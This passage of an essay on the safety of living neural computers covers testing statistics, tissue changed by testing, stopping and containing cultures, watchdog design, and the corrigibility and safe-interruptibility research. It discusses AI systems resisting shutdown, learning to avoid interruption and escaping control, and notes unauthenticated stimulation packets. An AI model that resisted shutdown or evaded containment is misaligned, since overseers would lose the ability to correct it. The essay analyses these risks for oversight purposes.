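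Trained living networks also can't be produced quickly in large numbers. A company with enough processors can start a thousand copies of a software model in minutes. A thousand more CL1 units would cost $35 million at the list price, the cells would take time to grow, and each culture would need its own training. Since 2023, Hinton has warned that copies of a digital model can pool what they learn by sharing changes to their weights, and he cites this as one reason digital AI may overtake human intelligence. Cultures can't share learning this way because the connections in one don't correspond to those in another.

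These protections have gaps. The encoder, decoder and feedback rule are ordinary files, and trained software may account for much of the *Doom* player's ability. A thief could take the files, attach a new culture and recover part of that ability with some retraining. The tissue may become portable as well. Stokes and colleagues sent vitrified organoids from Michigan to New York by overnight delivery, in a container rated to stay cold for 21 days. A living network capable of trying to spread wouldn't have to copy itself if it had internet access, because it could set ordinary software to work on its behalf.

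Present cultures can't be copied, but this adds almost nothing to safety, because they can't plan an escape and contain little worth stealing. The lack of a saved copy to inspect already matters on a small scale, since someone who connects a culture to a robot arm can't reload it after an accident to find the cause. Protection from copying might matter a great deal for a much larger network that could make plans, but being unable to inspect a saved copy still looks like the bigger problem. Developers can try to protect software weights with encryption, access controls and limits on what leaves the data centre, whereas overseers of a living network have no comparable way to make up for the missing snapshot.

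Progress on snapshots would also weaken the protection against theft. If researchers learned to map a trained culture well enough to simulate it, overseers could test the simulation thousands of times, but it would be a file that someone could steal.

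## Testing systems that differ and that testing alters

A test of a system is informative only if people go on to use that system or an exact copy of it, and only if the testing hasn't changed it. Language models meet both conditions, though evaluators seldom mention this. Copies of a model are identical files, so testing one in effect tests them all, and the tests leave the model's weights unchanged.

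Software does not always meet the assumptions that testing leaves a system unchanged and that the tested system matches the one in use. A company may connect a tested model to new tools, for instance, but evaluators can then test the same weights again with the tools attached. Someone testing a living network usually has to give up one of these assumptions, because the test pulses may change the culture they intend to use, and any other culture they test instead has different wiring.

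### The Dresden digit study

Schottlender and colleagues had a culture tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and their study illustrates how little a high score can establish. They compared four ways of turning the brightness of each square into pulses. In rate encoding, brighter squares produced more frequent pulses. In burst encoding, brightness set the gaps between the pulses of a short burst. In time-to-first-spike encoding, a brighter square produced an earlier pulse, and in phase encoding, brightness shifted the pulses relative to a repeating cycle.

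The team reports the best session for each combination of encoding and decoder:

| Encoding | Decoder | Sessions | Accuracy before feedback | Accuracy with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | Earliest spikes | 55 | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| Rate | Spike counts | 3 | 85.9% | 62.1% |
| Rate | Earliest spikes | 7 | 67.2% | 62.8% |
| Phase | Spike counts | 2 | 72.7% | 52.5% |
| Time to first spike | Earliest spikes | 1 | 67.8% | 51.0% |

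Guessing would give 50%. Over 1,000 images, chance typically moves a score by about 1.6 percentage points, so the final 51.0% is no better than guessing.

Only the winning combination scored higher with feedback than before it. In the others, the pulses may have disrupted responses that the decoder relied on. The culture may also have drifted during the three-hour session while the decoder stayed fixed. Another possibility is that the scores before feedback came from images the team had already used to fit the decoder, which would make some drop likely however the culture behaved. The paper does not say whether they did.

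The amount of feedback also depended on the culture's accuracy. The slow pulses after wrong answers add up to about three minutes in a session at 95.6% accuracy and more than half an hour at 51%. A culture that began badly therefore received over ten times as much of the disruptive stimulation as one that did well, which may have made its performance worse.

### The best of 55 sessions

Comparing each encoding's best session favours the encoding with the most sessions, which here is burst encoding. Suppose all the encodings were equally good and session scores varied around the same average with a standard deviation of s. The best of 55 sessions would typically be 2.3s above that average, the best of seven 1.35s above it, and the best of three 0.85s above it, while a single session would on average match it. If s were 10 percentage points, burst encoding, with 55 sessions, would typically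 appear 23 points better than time-to-first-spike encoding, with one session, even though the two were equally good.

The actual gap was almost 45 points, so luck would explain it only if scores varied enormously between sessions. A breakdown of the burst sessions also suggests a real cause. The best score came from one of four sessions in which the team sent the images through moderately active electrodes and used four strong but not dominant electrodes for each kind of feedback. The best score was 87.6% in another 12 sessions, which used 16 electrodes for each kind of feedback, and 83.3% in the remaining 39, which included electrodes that drifted or dominated the recording. If only luck mattered, the best session would have had a 71% chance of being among the 39 and a 7% chance of being among the four.

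The choice of electrodes therefore probably mattered. But Schottlender and colleagues report no similar search for the other encodings, which might also have improved with better electrodes. They add that spreading the feedback over more electrodes lowered accuracy to below its level before feedback. In their figures, this happened only in the sessions with drifting electrodes. In the other 12 sessions, accuracy rose slightly, from 86.9% to 87.6%.

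The paper presents the accuracies as evidence about a single culture, not as estimates for cultures in general, and describes plans to repeat the work on others. It also notes that the sessions used different settings instead of repeating the same one, so nobody knows how often the best set-up would reach 95.6%, even in the same culture.

With three hours of rest after every session, the 68 sessions in the table would have taken at least 17 days. The paper doesn't give their order, so a comparison between two encodings may also compare a younger culture with an older one. In later experiments, the team found activity concentrated in one part of the array, and accuracy fell even with the improved choice of electrodes.

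### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

A classifier with 95.6% accuracy makes a mistake about once in 23 images, so testers can measure its error rate in an afternoon. Safety tests often concern much rarer failures. With a failure rate of p, the chance of a clean record over n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with such a record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

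(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

Adding the digit study's three hours of rest after every 1,000 trials would lengthen the test from nearly four days to 7.5. In the earlier illustration of drift, a safety test expired after about five days, so this one would expire before it finished.

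Testing for longer would not solve this, because a CL1 culture lives for six months at most, which leaves time for about 730 sessions. Even if the culture never failed, testers could only show that it failed less than once in about 240,000 trials, and it would be dead by the end of testing. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take two years.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent and that the failure rate is constant. In a culture, one abnormal state may affect hundreds of trials in a row, so 30,000 trials can contain much less information than 30,000 independent ones. If the failure rate rises during the week, a test with no failures puts an upper limit only on the week's average rate, while users will face the higher rate reached by the end.

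Thirty cultures tested in parallel could complete the 30,000 trials in one session each, but the result would again be an average. If 29 cultures never failed and the thirtieth failed once in every 333 trials, testers would find a group rate of one failure in 10,000. A buyer of the thirtieth culture would then have a system that failed thirty times as often as certified.

### When the test changes the tissue

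Testing may also alter a culture independently of the passing of time. Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, placed three organoids on arrays of 4,096 electrodes. Each test session delivered ten pulses, 30 seconds apart, through a line of electrodes. Two organoids had sessions on days 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The third, the same age, had its first session on day 7.

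On day 7, the third organoid responded on 93% of the electrodes. The other two responded on 9.5% and 12%, down from 94% and 42% on the first day. The paper refers to five prior sessions, but its schedule lists only four, so the organoids had received about 40 test pulses by then.

How much the organoids had changed by day 7 depends on the measure. The first pulse that day still produced about 37,000 extra spikes in one organoid, compared with 50,000 on day 1, and 42,000 in the other, compared with 46,000. The response then fell sharply with later pulses, and the average over all the pulses in a session dropped from 32,000 spikes on day 1 to 8,500 on day 7 in the first organoid and from 15,000 to 10,500 in the second. An evaluator who sent one pulse a day instead of ten would have found both organoids largely unchanged and missed that their responses now weakened much faster.

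Earlier studies had also reported changes after repeated stimulation, but Nadimi and colleagues point out that every organoid in those studies received it, so ordinary development could have caused the changes. They included an untested organoid to rule this out, and they write that the collapse "cannot be attributed to maturation, viability decline, or array degradation". That claim is too strong for a single control. If stimulation had no lasting effect and the three organoids merely differed, the control would still have had a one-in-three chance of being the most responsive. One of the tested organoids also swung from 72% of electrodes on day 2 to 14% on day 3 and 100% on day 4, so a low figure on day 7 might have been another swing. Nadimi and colleagues call for more controls, and for rest periods to find out whether the tissue recovers.

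The pulses were also strong, each nominally carrying about a hundred times the charge of a feedback pulse in the digit study. Gentler tests may alter a culture less, but the evidence is mixed. *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks* cites one study in which slow stimulation had no effect on later responses. In another study, 40 slow pulses at each of six electrodes shifted the spontaneous activity of every culture for at least an hour, in a different way for each culture. Wagenaar and colleagues largely failed to find test pulses weak enough to avoid setting off bursts across the whole culture.

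The pace of testing can also affect the response. *Investigating the reliability of the evoked response in human iPSCs-derived neuronal networks* compared a pulse every ten seconds with a pulse every five. Cultures of purely excitatory neurons responded equally well to both. Cultures that also contained inhibitory neurons responded more weakly at the faster pace, which the authors attribute to incomplete recovery. Liu and colleagues left two seconds between stimuli when measuring their organoids' responses to different pulses. This may have been enough for their weaker pulses, but a tester can't assume it will suit other tissue.

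Even routine care can interfere with testing. In *Information encoding and decoding in in-vitro neural networks on micro electrode arrays* (2024), a culture's responses differed between two days, and changes in activity coincided with feeding. Fresh nutrient fluid changes the cells' energy supply, and replacing the fluid may disturb the cells mechanically. Two test results could therefore differ because a technician fed the culture between tests.

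These effects could make a safety test unreliable. An evaluator might send a certain pulse pattern a thousand times to confirm that it does not trigger a dangerous movement. If repetition weakens the response, the test itself may cause the culture to pass. The same culture might react strongly to the pattern after a month without it.

Feedback makes it harder to test a culture without changing it. In a closed loop, the culture receives feedback after every action, so testing the complete system also trains it. Switching the feedback off would reduce the change, but the evaluator would then be testing a different system from the one people will use.

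### More tests or more cultures

An evaluator can avoid changing the working culture by testing others grown in the same way. How much this reveals depends on how similar the cultures are. Suppose the evaluator tests k cultures for m sessions each and averages the scores. If σ_b is the standard deviation between cultures and σ_w the standard deviation between sessions of the same culture, the standard error of the average is

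SE = √(σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km))

More sessions shrink only the second term. With five cultures, the standard error can never fall below σ_b/√5, however long the testing continues. If both standard deviations are 10 percentage points (an assumption for illustration), the results are:

| Cultures | Sessions each | Total sessions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 4.6 |
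| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.4 |

Testing twenty cultures once gives a better estimate than testing five cultures a thousand times, but published work tends to use many sessions and few cultures. The digit study had one culture, and in the second stage of the navigation study, Zhou and colleagues pooled the scores of five cultures in each group.

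An average is also the wrong measure if an occasional culture might be dangerous. The evaluator then has to apply the calculation for rare failures to whole cultures. If five cultures all behave safely, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that fewer than 45% of such cultures are dangerous. Lowering that limit to 5% would require 59 cultures to pass. Renting 59 CL1 units at $300 a week each would cost $17,700 a week. A company selling a safety-critical product could afford that, but most laboratories could not.

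Those cultures would also have to be representative of the ones customers receive. If they all came from one batch of stem cells, testing them would provide little information about the next batch. A full version of the formula would have a third term for variation between batches, and only testing more batches would shrink it.

### The same cells, different activity

Biologists have become better at growing organoids that resemble one another. Paola Arlotta of Harvard said in the Broad Institute's *Human brain organoids come of age* that each one used to be "its own snowflake". Her team examined gene activity in 166,242 cells from 21 organoids and found virtually the same collection of cell types in 95% of the organoids, with no more variation than between natural brains (Velasco, Kedaigle and colleagues, 2019, *Individual brain organoids reproducibly form cell diversity of the human cerebral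 cortex*). *Cross-site reproducibility of human cortical organoids reveals consistent cell type composition* (Glass, Waxman and colleagues, 2023) extended this kind of comparison to organoids grown at different sites.

These organoids came from guided methods, in which technicians add chemicals that steer the cells towards one brain region. Unguided organoids organise themselves and vary more. *Deciphering brain organoid heterogeneity by identifying key quality determinants* describes organoids grown from 12 stem cell lines by an unguided method. After 30 days, some had several of the fluid-filled spaces around which new neurons form, and others had none.

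These systems vary partly because stem-cell lines differ genetically and in quality, and because small differences in handling can change how cells develop. Organoids without blood vessels also starve at the centre, and *Neurons in a Dish*, a review of such models, lists the resulting dead tissue among the reasons that cells develop inconsistently. *Mapping the Cerebral Organoid Landscape*, another review, reports that batches still differ even when laboratories follow supposedly standard protocols.

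However, living computers made of similar cells may still behave differently. The studies by Velasco and Glass and their colleagues identified which kinds of cell were present, but didn't show much about how the cells connect or respond. People's brains, for example, have nearly the same cell types, yet people behave in very different ways.

In *Electrophysiological development and functional plasticity in dissociated human cerebral organoids* (2026), Pavlinek, Guerrisi and colleagues grew unguided organoids from six stem-cell lines, then separated the cells and spread them over electrodes in small wells to record their electrical activity. Connections between electrodes increased over five weeks in all six lines, but the firing rate rose significantly in only three. In two lines, only some of the wells developed bursts across the whole network.

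The team studied KOLF2.1J most closely, a line that other researchers have proposed as a common reference. Two batches developed network bursts and a third did not, although its cells fired. The two bursting batches differed in how often they burst and how closely their neurons fired together. When the team applied a chemical that strengthens synapses, firing increased in both experiments, but synchrony and network bursts barely increased in the second.

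Some of this variation came from the cells themselves. The two lines with the lowest firing rates appeared to consist mainly of cells from the hindbrain instead of the cortex. Wells with more empty space between clumps of cells also tended to have higher firing rates. Pavlinek and colleagues expect guided organoids to behave more consistently, but add that "this remains to be tested". Even if they are right, spontaneous firing differs from the behaviour of a trained network, which also depends on the stimulation it has received.

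The Braille experiment is more hopeful. Accuracy rose when Liu and colleagues combined the responses of three organoids, so a trained classifier can evidently make use of organoids that differ. An evaluator would still want to know which letters each organoid got wrong.

### Standard tissue, standard timing

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 aim to reduce this variation. The largest is a new centre funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with contracts worth $87 million over the first three years, according to *NIH Advances Organoid Infrastructure and Support for Animal Retirement* (Cobb, 2025). NIH plans to use robots to grow organoids, analyse over 100,000 samples a day, and share its protocols and living organoids with other laboratories. It also plans to use machine learning to adjust the protocols as results come in. But NIH's *Standardized Organoid Modeling Center to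 Reduce Reliance on Animal Modeling* (2025) puts liver, lung, heart and intestine first and leaves brain organoids for later. And because the centre is meant to replace animals in medical research, it may have little reason to standardise how organoids respond to a computing task.

Other groups are working on neural tissue itself. *Single rosette-based generation of uniform cortical assembloids* describes growing tissue from single rosettes, the rings that early neural cells form, and reports less variation between batches than with widely used protocols, again measured by gene activity. *Towards learning and memory risk assessment with human brain organoids*, which is about screening chemicals for harm to the brain, mentions a method that produces thousands of comparable organoids per batch. It also suggests minimum standards, including the right mix of cells and the expected reaction to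 chemicals known to damage neurons. The second standard is closer to what an evaluator of living computers needs because it tests what the tissue does. A similar standard for computing might specify how a new culture should respond to a fixed set of pulses before training.

Standard equipment also removes errors in timing. Nadimi and colleagues' recordings contained no markers for the stimulation pulses, so the team had to infer when each pulse occurred from the burst that followed. They also found that using the wrong default sampling rate shifted spikes by up to tens of seconds relative to the pulses, enough to create or hide an effect.

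Hogan and colleagues guarantee that the CL1's programming interface runs commands to the same electrode in a fixed order, starts none earlier than requested, and starts electrodes together after a synchronisation command. If the machine lacks the capacity for a set of pulses, it rejects the whole set instead of delivering part of it. An evaluator can therefore be confident that two cultures received the same sequence of commands.

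The currents may still differ slightly between machines. Hogan and colleagues think it matters more that a pulse is the same in every trial than whether it is exactly 1.1 or 1.2 microamps. This is sensible for repeated trials on one machine, but comparing cultures on different machines would also require checking the machines against each other, since 1.2 microamps is 9% more than 1.1.

Laboratories also lack common tests. In their survey of the field, Schottlender and colleagues list the lack of benchmarks and shared coding schemes among its main limitations, and propose a common protocol for encoding, decoding and benchmarking. A shared protocol would make results easier to compare, but identical pulses would still produce different responses in different cultures. Talavera and Ulmann consider such unpredictable systems unsuitable for critical tasks that require accuracy.

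### A workable way to test

Testing an airbag uses it up, so manufacturers fire a sample from each batch and rely on the rest being similar. A company that wanted to use a culture could do something comparable with sister cultures, grown from the same stem cells in the same batch and trained in the same way. It would test some of them hard, including with inputs that might damage them, and keep others for use.

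Cultures differ from one another much more than airbags from one batch do, so the company would also have to examine the individual culture. It could record that culture's responses to a short standard set of pulses and compare them with the range among its sister cultures. If the responses fell outside that range, the sister cultures' test results would not apply to it. If they fell inside, the results would be more likely to apply, but a short test may miss a rare response.

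To find out what the testing itself does, the company would need sham tests. Technicians would connect some sister cultures to the same machines, feed them on the same schedule and leave them for the same length of time, but send no test pulses. With B for a culture's score on the standard pulses before the main test and A for its score afterwards, the effect of testing is

(A − B)tested − (A − B)sham

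The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as ageing. But both groups receive the standard pulses, which could have their own effect. A third group that receives them only at the end, like the untested organoid in Nadimi and colleagues' experiment, would reveal that effect. The pulses may not be negligible. In *Time-Dependent Increase in Network Response to Stimulation*, the five-minute measurement before training included 150 pulses, one every two seconds.

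Preregistration would keep a company from reporting only its best session. Before testing, the company would publish the encoding, the number of cultures and sessions, the definition of a failure and the rule for stopping. Afterwards, it would report every session. The active electrodes differ between cultures, so the company could not specify them in advance, but it could specify how to choose them. For the digit study, this would mean applying the winning procedure to perhaps twenty new cultures and reporting the whole spread of results. The average would probably be below 95.6%, but it would be much more useful to a buyer.

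This is more than regulators ask of drivers and pilots, who also differ from one another and learn from their tests. Examiners can license them after a few hours because they have the records of millions of earlier drivers, which show how test results relate to later accidents, and can assume that practice makes a driver better. Nobody has such records for living networks, and in Nadimi and colleagues' experiment, the organoids with the most practice responded least.

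Even a careful test would go out of date, so monitoring has to continue while the culture is in use. After activity became concentrated in one part of their array, Schottlender and colleagues named monitoring of the tissue as an important direction for research. Monitoring can mostly use the culture's responses during its ordinary work, which need no extra pulses. It should compare responses early and late in a session, because organoids like Nadimi and colleagues' would look healthy at the start of each day. It should also include a log of every feeding.

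Ordinary work also adds to the evidence on failures, provided software can recognise them. At the digit study's pace, a culture handles 4,000 inputs a day, and each day without a failure counts towards the 30,000 trials. This evidence covers only the kinds of input the culture normally receives, so unusual and dangerous inputs still have to be tested on its sister cultures.

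## Stopping and containing a living system

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to decide what to stop. Shutting down a software model is a single step, but shutting down a living computer could mean disconnecting its outputs, ending the stimulation, silencing the cells or cutting off their life support. Cutting off life support is the most drastic option but also the slowest, so it makes a poor emergency stop.

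| Action | Time to take effect | Reversible? | What the tissue does meanwhile | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the outputs | Milliseconds | Yes | Keeps firing and changing | What the blocked actions would have caused |
| Stop the stimulation | About a millisecond | Pulses can resume, but the network may have changed | Fires spontaneously | Responses to further inputs |
| Silence with a drug | Seconds to minutes | Usually, for some hours | Rewires and becomes more excitable | Activity in progress |
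| Silence with light | Milliseconds | Yes, but only modified cells respond | Stays alive, with little firing | Activity in progress |
| Silence with cold | Minutes | Probably, if brief | Slows down | Activity in progress |
| End life support | Hours to days | For roughly the first 12 hours | Weakens, then dies | Eventually everything except recordings |

### Outputs and pulses

Of these steps, only disconnecting the outputs directly prevents harm. The decoder is ordinary software, so a program can discard its commands. A switch can also cut the power to a motor. Neither method depends on how the tissue behaves. Researchers can keep recording from the culture, although in a closed loop its blocked actions no longer affect the next stimulus.

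The CL1's programming interface has an interrupt command for stopping stimulation. Hogan and colleagues guarantee that an interruption takes effect only between pulses. A typical pulse has a negative phase and an equal positive one, so stopping halfway through would leave behind electric charge that can damage the electrodes and the cells. Waiting for a pulse to finish delays the stop by well under a millisecond.

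Neurons fire even without stimulation, and a decoder that is still running will turn those spikes into actions. If an operator stops the pulses but leaves a robot arm connected, the arm could keep moving while the neurons receive no information about its surroundings. It is therefore safer to disconnect the outputs first. The operator should also start a recording straight away, because the CL1 can include a short stretch of activity from before the recording began.

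### Silencing the cells

Tetrodotoxin, the drug that blocks spikes, works almost immediately. In *Rewiring of neuronal networks during synaptic silencing*, it reduced neurons' responses to electrical pulses to less than 1% of normal. The dose has to be high enough, because a lower one left about a quarter of the spikes in human neurons, according to *An Electrophysiological and Pharmacological Study of the Properties of Human iPSC-Derived Neurons*. Washing the drug out takes about half an hour with the procedure in *A transcription-dependent increase in miniature EPSC frequency accompanies late-phase plasticity*, which consists of three changes of fluid ten minutes apart and a short rest.

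Silencing neurons for a long time can harm them. In *The Association between Hypoxia-Induced Low Activity and Apoptosis*, Taxis di Bordonia e Valnigra, Hassink and colleagues (2022) silenced cultures of cortical neurons with tetrodotoxin for between three and 24 hours. Cultures silenced for three or six hours recovered completely. After 12 hours of silencing, the overall firing rate recovered, but about 30% fewer electrodes detected activity. Cultures silenced for 24 hours did not recover, and many cells had begun to die.

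Only four cultures received the drug for 24 hours, and the team could not rule out that it killed cells by some means other than silencing them. Other laboratories have kept hippocampal neurons silent for days without this damage, so 12 hours is not a universal limit. The result is still a reason for operators not to assume that a drugged culture is safely paused.

The surviving cells also change. In *N-methyl-D-aspartate receptors mediate activity-dependent down-regulation of potassium channel genes*, rat neurons were more excitable after 48 hours of silence. *Human iPSC-Derived Cortical Neurons Display Homeostatic Plasticity* reports that silenced human neurons responded more strongly to glutamate. If an operator restarts a culture after two days, the same pulses could therefore produce a larger response, and a safety test from before the silence might no longer apply.

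Using light to control neurons that have been modified to respond to it may avoid some of this. *Optogenetic feedback control of neural activity* describes software that monitored a culture's firing rate and used light to raise or lower it. The team found no compensating change in firing after long periods of this control, and suggested that blocking the signals between cells may have a different effect from reducing how often they fire.

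Stopping a culture by cooling it would take a drop of more than a few degrees. Researchers who study animals can silence a patch of cortex by cooling it to about 20°C. In *Hypothermia improves neuronal network recovery in a human-derived in vitro model*, Voogd, Thijs and colleagues (2024) kept human neurons at 34°C in low oxygen, and the networks went on bursting at about half their usual rate for 34 hours. They recovered better than networks at 37°C, while networks at 39°C lost their function permanently. Mild cooling is therefore more useful for protecting a culture when its life support fails than for stopping it.

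### How long neurons last without life support

When a person's heart stops, the brain's electrical activity disappears in well under a minute. A culture lasts much longer because it is a thin layer of cells under a comparatively large pool of fluid that still contains oxygen and sugar.

In a study of rat neurons, le Feber, Tzafi Pavlidou and colleagues (2016), in *Progression of Neuronal Damage in an In Vitro Model*, replaced most of the air above their cultures with nitrogen and measured the oxygen in the fluid. Its pressure in millimetres of mercury, t hours after the switch, was roughly

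p(t) = 23 + 137 exp(−t/0.95)

The oxygen level started at 160 and took more than two hours to fall to 35, about normal in a living brain. Firing fell early on, then partly recovered after about six hours although oxygen was still low. The network's changes were reversible if the air returned within 12 hours. All activity stopped after about 30 hours.

Human neurons may last longer. Those in Voogd and colleagues' experiment took up to 42 hours to fall silent at normal temperature. Six hours after oxygen returned, they were firing at 54% of their original rate, but network-wide bursts had recovered to only 29%. In *Human Platelet‐Derived Extracellular Vesicles Are Internalized*, human neurons that spent 24 hours in low oxygen were firing at their original rate three days later.

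Cultures also lose activity slowly as their nutrients run out. In the same study, control cultures with normal oxygen still fired at 71.5% of their original rate 48 hours after their last change of fluid. Taxis di Bordonia e Valnigra and colleagues saw a larger drop, to about 30% after a day, but fresh fluid reversed it.

None of these experiments involved switching off a CL1, where the pumps, heating and gas supply might all fail together. A sealed chamber could also run out of oxygen sooner than an open dish. But the results suggest that a culture could keep producing spikes for hours after someone cut power to its life support. If the electronics had a separate power supply, the decoder could keep turning those spikes into commands.

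Ending life support also destroys more evidence than other ways of stopping the system. Unless someone chemically fixes the tissue in time to map its wiring, only recordings of the trained network would remain. Whether killing the culture would also be morally wrong is a separate question.

### A lost connection in the *Doom* system

In one version of Cole's *Doom* program, the CL1 and the computer that runs the game exchange data over a network ten times a second by default. They use UDP, which does not resend lost packets. If someone unplugs the network cable, the CL1 must either keep running or stop without instructions.

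DOOM Neuron's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a command is missing. On the page about the program that runs on the CL1, a missing command means "continue with previous stimulation", and the sample code skips the stimulation step. The code on the *neural interface* page instead fills in zeros for the missing command and interrupts whatever was running, which is described there as a "safe fallback". The pages may describe different versions, so an overseer would need to check the installed program.

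The difference matters more when each burst of pulses is longer. Both pages use one pulse at a time, so there would be almost nothing to continue. But DOOM Neuron's architecture page lists a setting of 500 pulses per burst. At the encoder's usual 4 to 40 pulses a second, such a burst would last between 12.5 seconds and about two minutes. If the CL1 used that setting and continued the previous stimulation, the culture would keep receiving pulses based on a game state that had long since changed.

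The program also has a command to interrupt feedback pulses. DOOM Neuron's *feedback system* describes the command as another packet from the game computer, so it can't get through when the connection is down. The feedback is short, though, and the usual signal for killing an enemy, 40 pulses at 20 a second, ends by itself after two seconds.

A break in the other direction, from the CL1 to the game computer, could be worse. If the spike counts don't arrive, the game computer substitutes zeros and the player moves at random, as in Cole's ablation with zeros. This is harmless in *Doom*, but a robot with the same design would make ten random movements a second if a cable came loose.

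### Watchdog timers

An overseer would want the system to enter a safe state automatically if the connection is lost, because the people who could intervene may also be unable to see what it is doing. On trains, for example, compressed air keeps the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train.

A watchdog timer does the same for electronics. It measures the time since the last valid command, and acts if

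t(now) − t(last command) > T

where T is the longest gap that the engineers will tolerate. On a CL1, the watchdog would interrupt every electrode, clear any queued pulses and refuse new ones until a person had checked the system. It would leave the pumps and heating on. A second watchdog, on the robot, would make it hold still or apply a brake.

A longer T causes fewer false stops but delays real ones. Suppose the network loses 1% of packets at random and commands arrive ten times a second. A watchdog that acts after three missed commands will cause about one false stop a day. If it waits for five, or half a second, it should cause about one in 30 years. Real networks often lose several packets in a row, so the actual rate would be higher, and the engineers would have to measure it.

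The watchdog should run separately from the main program, which may be the part that has crashed. The CL1's existing software checks monitor timing instead. Its interface raises an error when a control loop falls behind schedule, and it limits how long the loop may spend catching up, which Hogan and colleagues also call a watchdog. But the *Doom* loop does not wait for packets, so it can stay on schedule even if nothing is running at the other end. Cortical Labs notes that its simulator does not raise the timing error, so engineers have to test that check on a real machine.

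The CL1 should also enforce limits on the pulses. According to the documentation for the *Doom* program, currents above 2.5 microamps may damage neurons, yet its example of feedback after a surprising kill reaches 4.0 microamps. Cole mentions a function that caps such currents, but it apparently runs on the game computer. The sample code for receiving feedback on the CL1 checks only that the current and pulse rate are above zero. The packets also have no field to prove who sent them, so anyone who could reach the right port might be able to stimulate the culture.

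### Corrigibility and safe interruption

A stop can also affect what a system learns. AI researchers have studied two versions of this problem. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues considered an agent that understands it may be switched off. Such an agent would normally have a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve its goal once it is off. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its developers' attempts to correct it, despite having a reason to resist.

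One of their approaches gives the agent a goal to pursue until someone presses its off switch, at which point its goal becomes shutting down. A correction term makes the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing the press. One gap is that an agent indifferent to the switch has no reason to keep it working. Soares and colleagues left the problem unsolved.

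*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) addresses a narrower problem that can arise without any planning. Its example is a robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes in a warehouse. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. If its learning algorithm counts these interruptions against going outside, the robot will learn to stay in, which nobody intended.

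Some algorithms avoid this bias. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow action a in situation s. After each action, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, α sets the size of the update and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The "max" picks the best action available in s′, whatever the robot actually does next, so a person who interrupts and forces a different action doesn't bias the estimate for the earlier action. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes, so interruptions do bias its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. Their proofs also require that the agent keep exploring and that interruptions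 leave it enough chances to do so.

### When stopping is an input

Nobody can make the same substitution in living tissue, because plasticity acts on the spikes that actually occurred. A culture has no table of estimates where someone could enter the action it would have taken. Stopping the stimulation changes the spikes, so the culture may learn from the stop.

There is some evidence that stopping stimulation can train a culture. In Shahaf and Marom's early experiments, the end of stimulation was the teaching signal, and the response it followed became faster and more reliable. If this works generally, an operator who stops stimulation right after a dangerous movement could make that movement more likely. DishBrain's silent condition, which gave better scores than no feedback, is weaker evidence that a pause can affect a culture.

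Experimenters could test whether cultures learn from interruptions. They would stop stimulating one group of cultures whenever a particular response occurred, and stop stimulating another group equally often but at unrelated times. If the response later became more or less common only in the first group, the cultures in that group had learned from the interruptions.

A better design would hide the interruption from the tissue. Software would block the decoded command, then switch the encoder to a simulation in which the robot had carried it out. The culture would keep receiving plausible input while the real robot stood still. This comes close to Orseau and Armstrong's mathematical approach, but it would work only as long as the simulation was accurate. The culture might learn something from a sudden mismatch.

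The *Doom* player's software needs similar care because PPO, the algorithm that trains it, learns from the actions the player actually took. Engineers should mark interrupted steps and leave them out of training, especially if a broken connection looks in the data like a culture that produced no spikes.

### Whether a living network has resisted shutdown

No published study shows a living network resisting shutdown. *Interplay between population firing stability and single neuron dynamics in hippocampal networks* (Slomowitz, Styr and colleagues, 2015) reports the result that looks most like resistance. Baclofen, a drug that weakens the signals between neurons, cut firing in cultures to 1.2% of its original rate. Firing recovered to 57% after a day and 103% after two, although the drug was still present and still worked. Washing the drug out raised firing to about three times its original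 rate.

The cultures had compensated for the drug, but this doesn't mean that they were trying to stay on. Many neurons become more excitable when activity is low, whatever the cause, much as a thermostat turns up the heating in a cold room. The experiment gave the cultures no warning of the drug and no way to avoid it. A drug that silences a network at first may not keep it silent for two days.

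To show that a culture resists being stopped, researchers would have to give it a warning and a way to respond. For example, a distinctive pulse pattern could come before some stops, and activity in one region of the chip could postpone them. In control cultures, the same activity would have no effect. If only the cultures that could postpone a stop learned to respond to the warning, that would be evidence of learned avoidance.

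That would still not show that the culture wishes to survive. It might have learned one response to one pattern, as in *Pong*. To support a stronger claim, researchers would have to show that the culture avoids a new kind of stop, after a different warning, without further training. They would also have to keep the software fixed. If the *Doom* player began to avoid interruptions that reduced its reward, PPO would be a likelier explanation than the neurons.

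### The case for easy containment

In some ways, a living computer should be easier to contain than software. It needs pumps, warmth and fresh fluid, so it can't survive for long outside its machine. It is in one place, and nobody can copy it. It is also slow, which leaves more time to react.

All of its influence on the world passes through a small number of electrodes and a decoder that engineers can inspect. If the decoder chooses among 54 actions ten times a second, it can transmit at most

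10 × log₂ 54 ≈ 58 bits per second

A limit of 58 bits a second would stop a network from sending out large files quickly, but it wouldn't by itself prevent harm. That rate is about seven characters of text a second, roughly the speed of a fast typist, and a single command can open a valve. The better reason for confidence in present cultures is that they can't plan anything.

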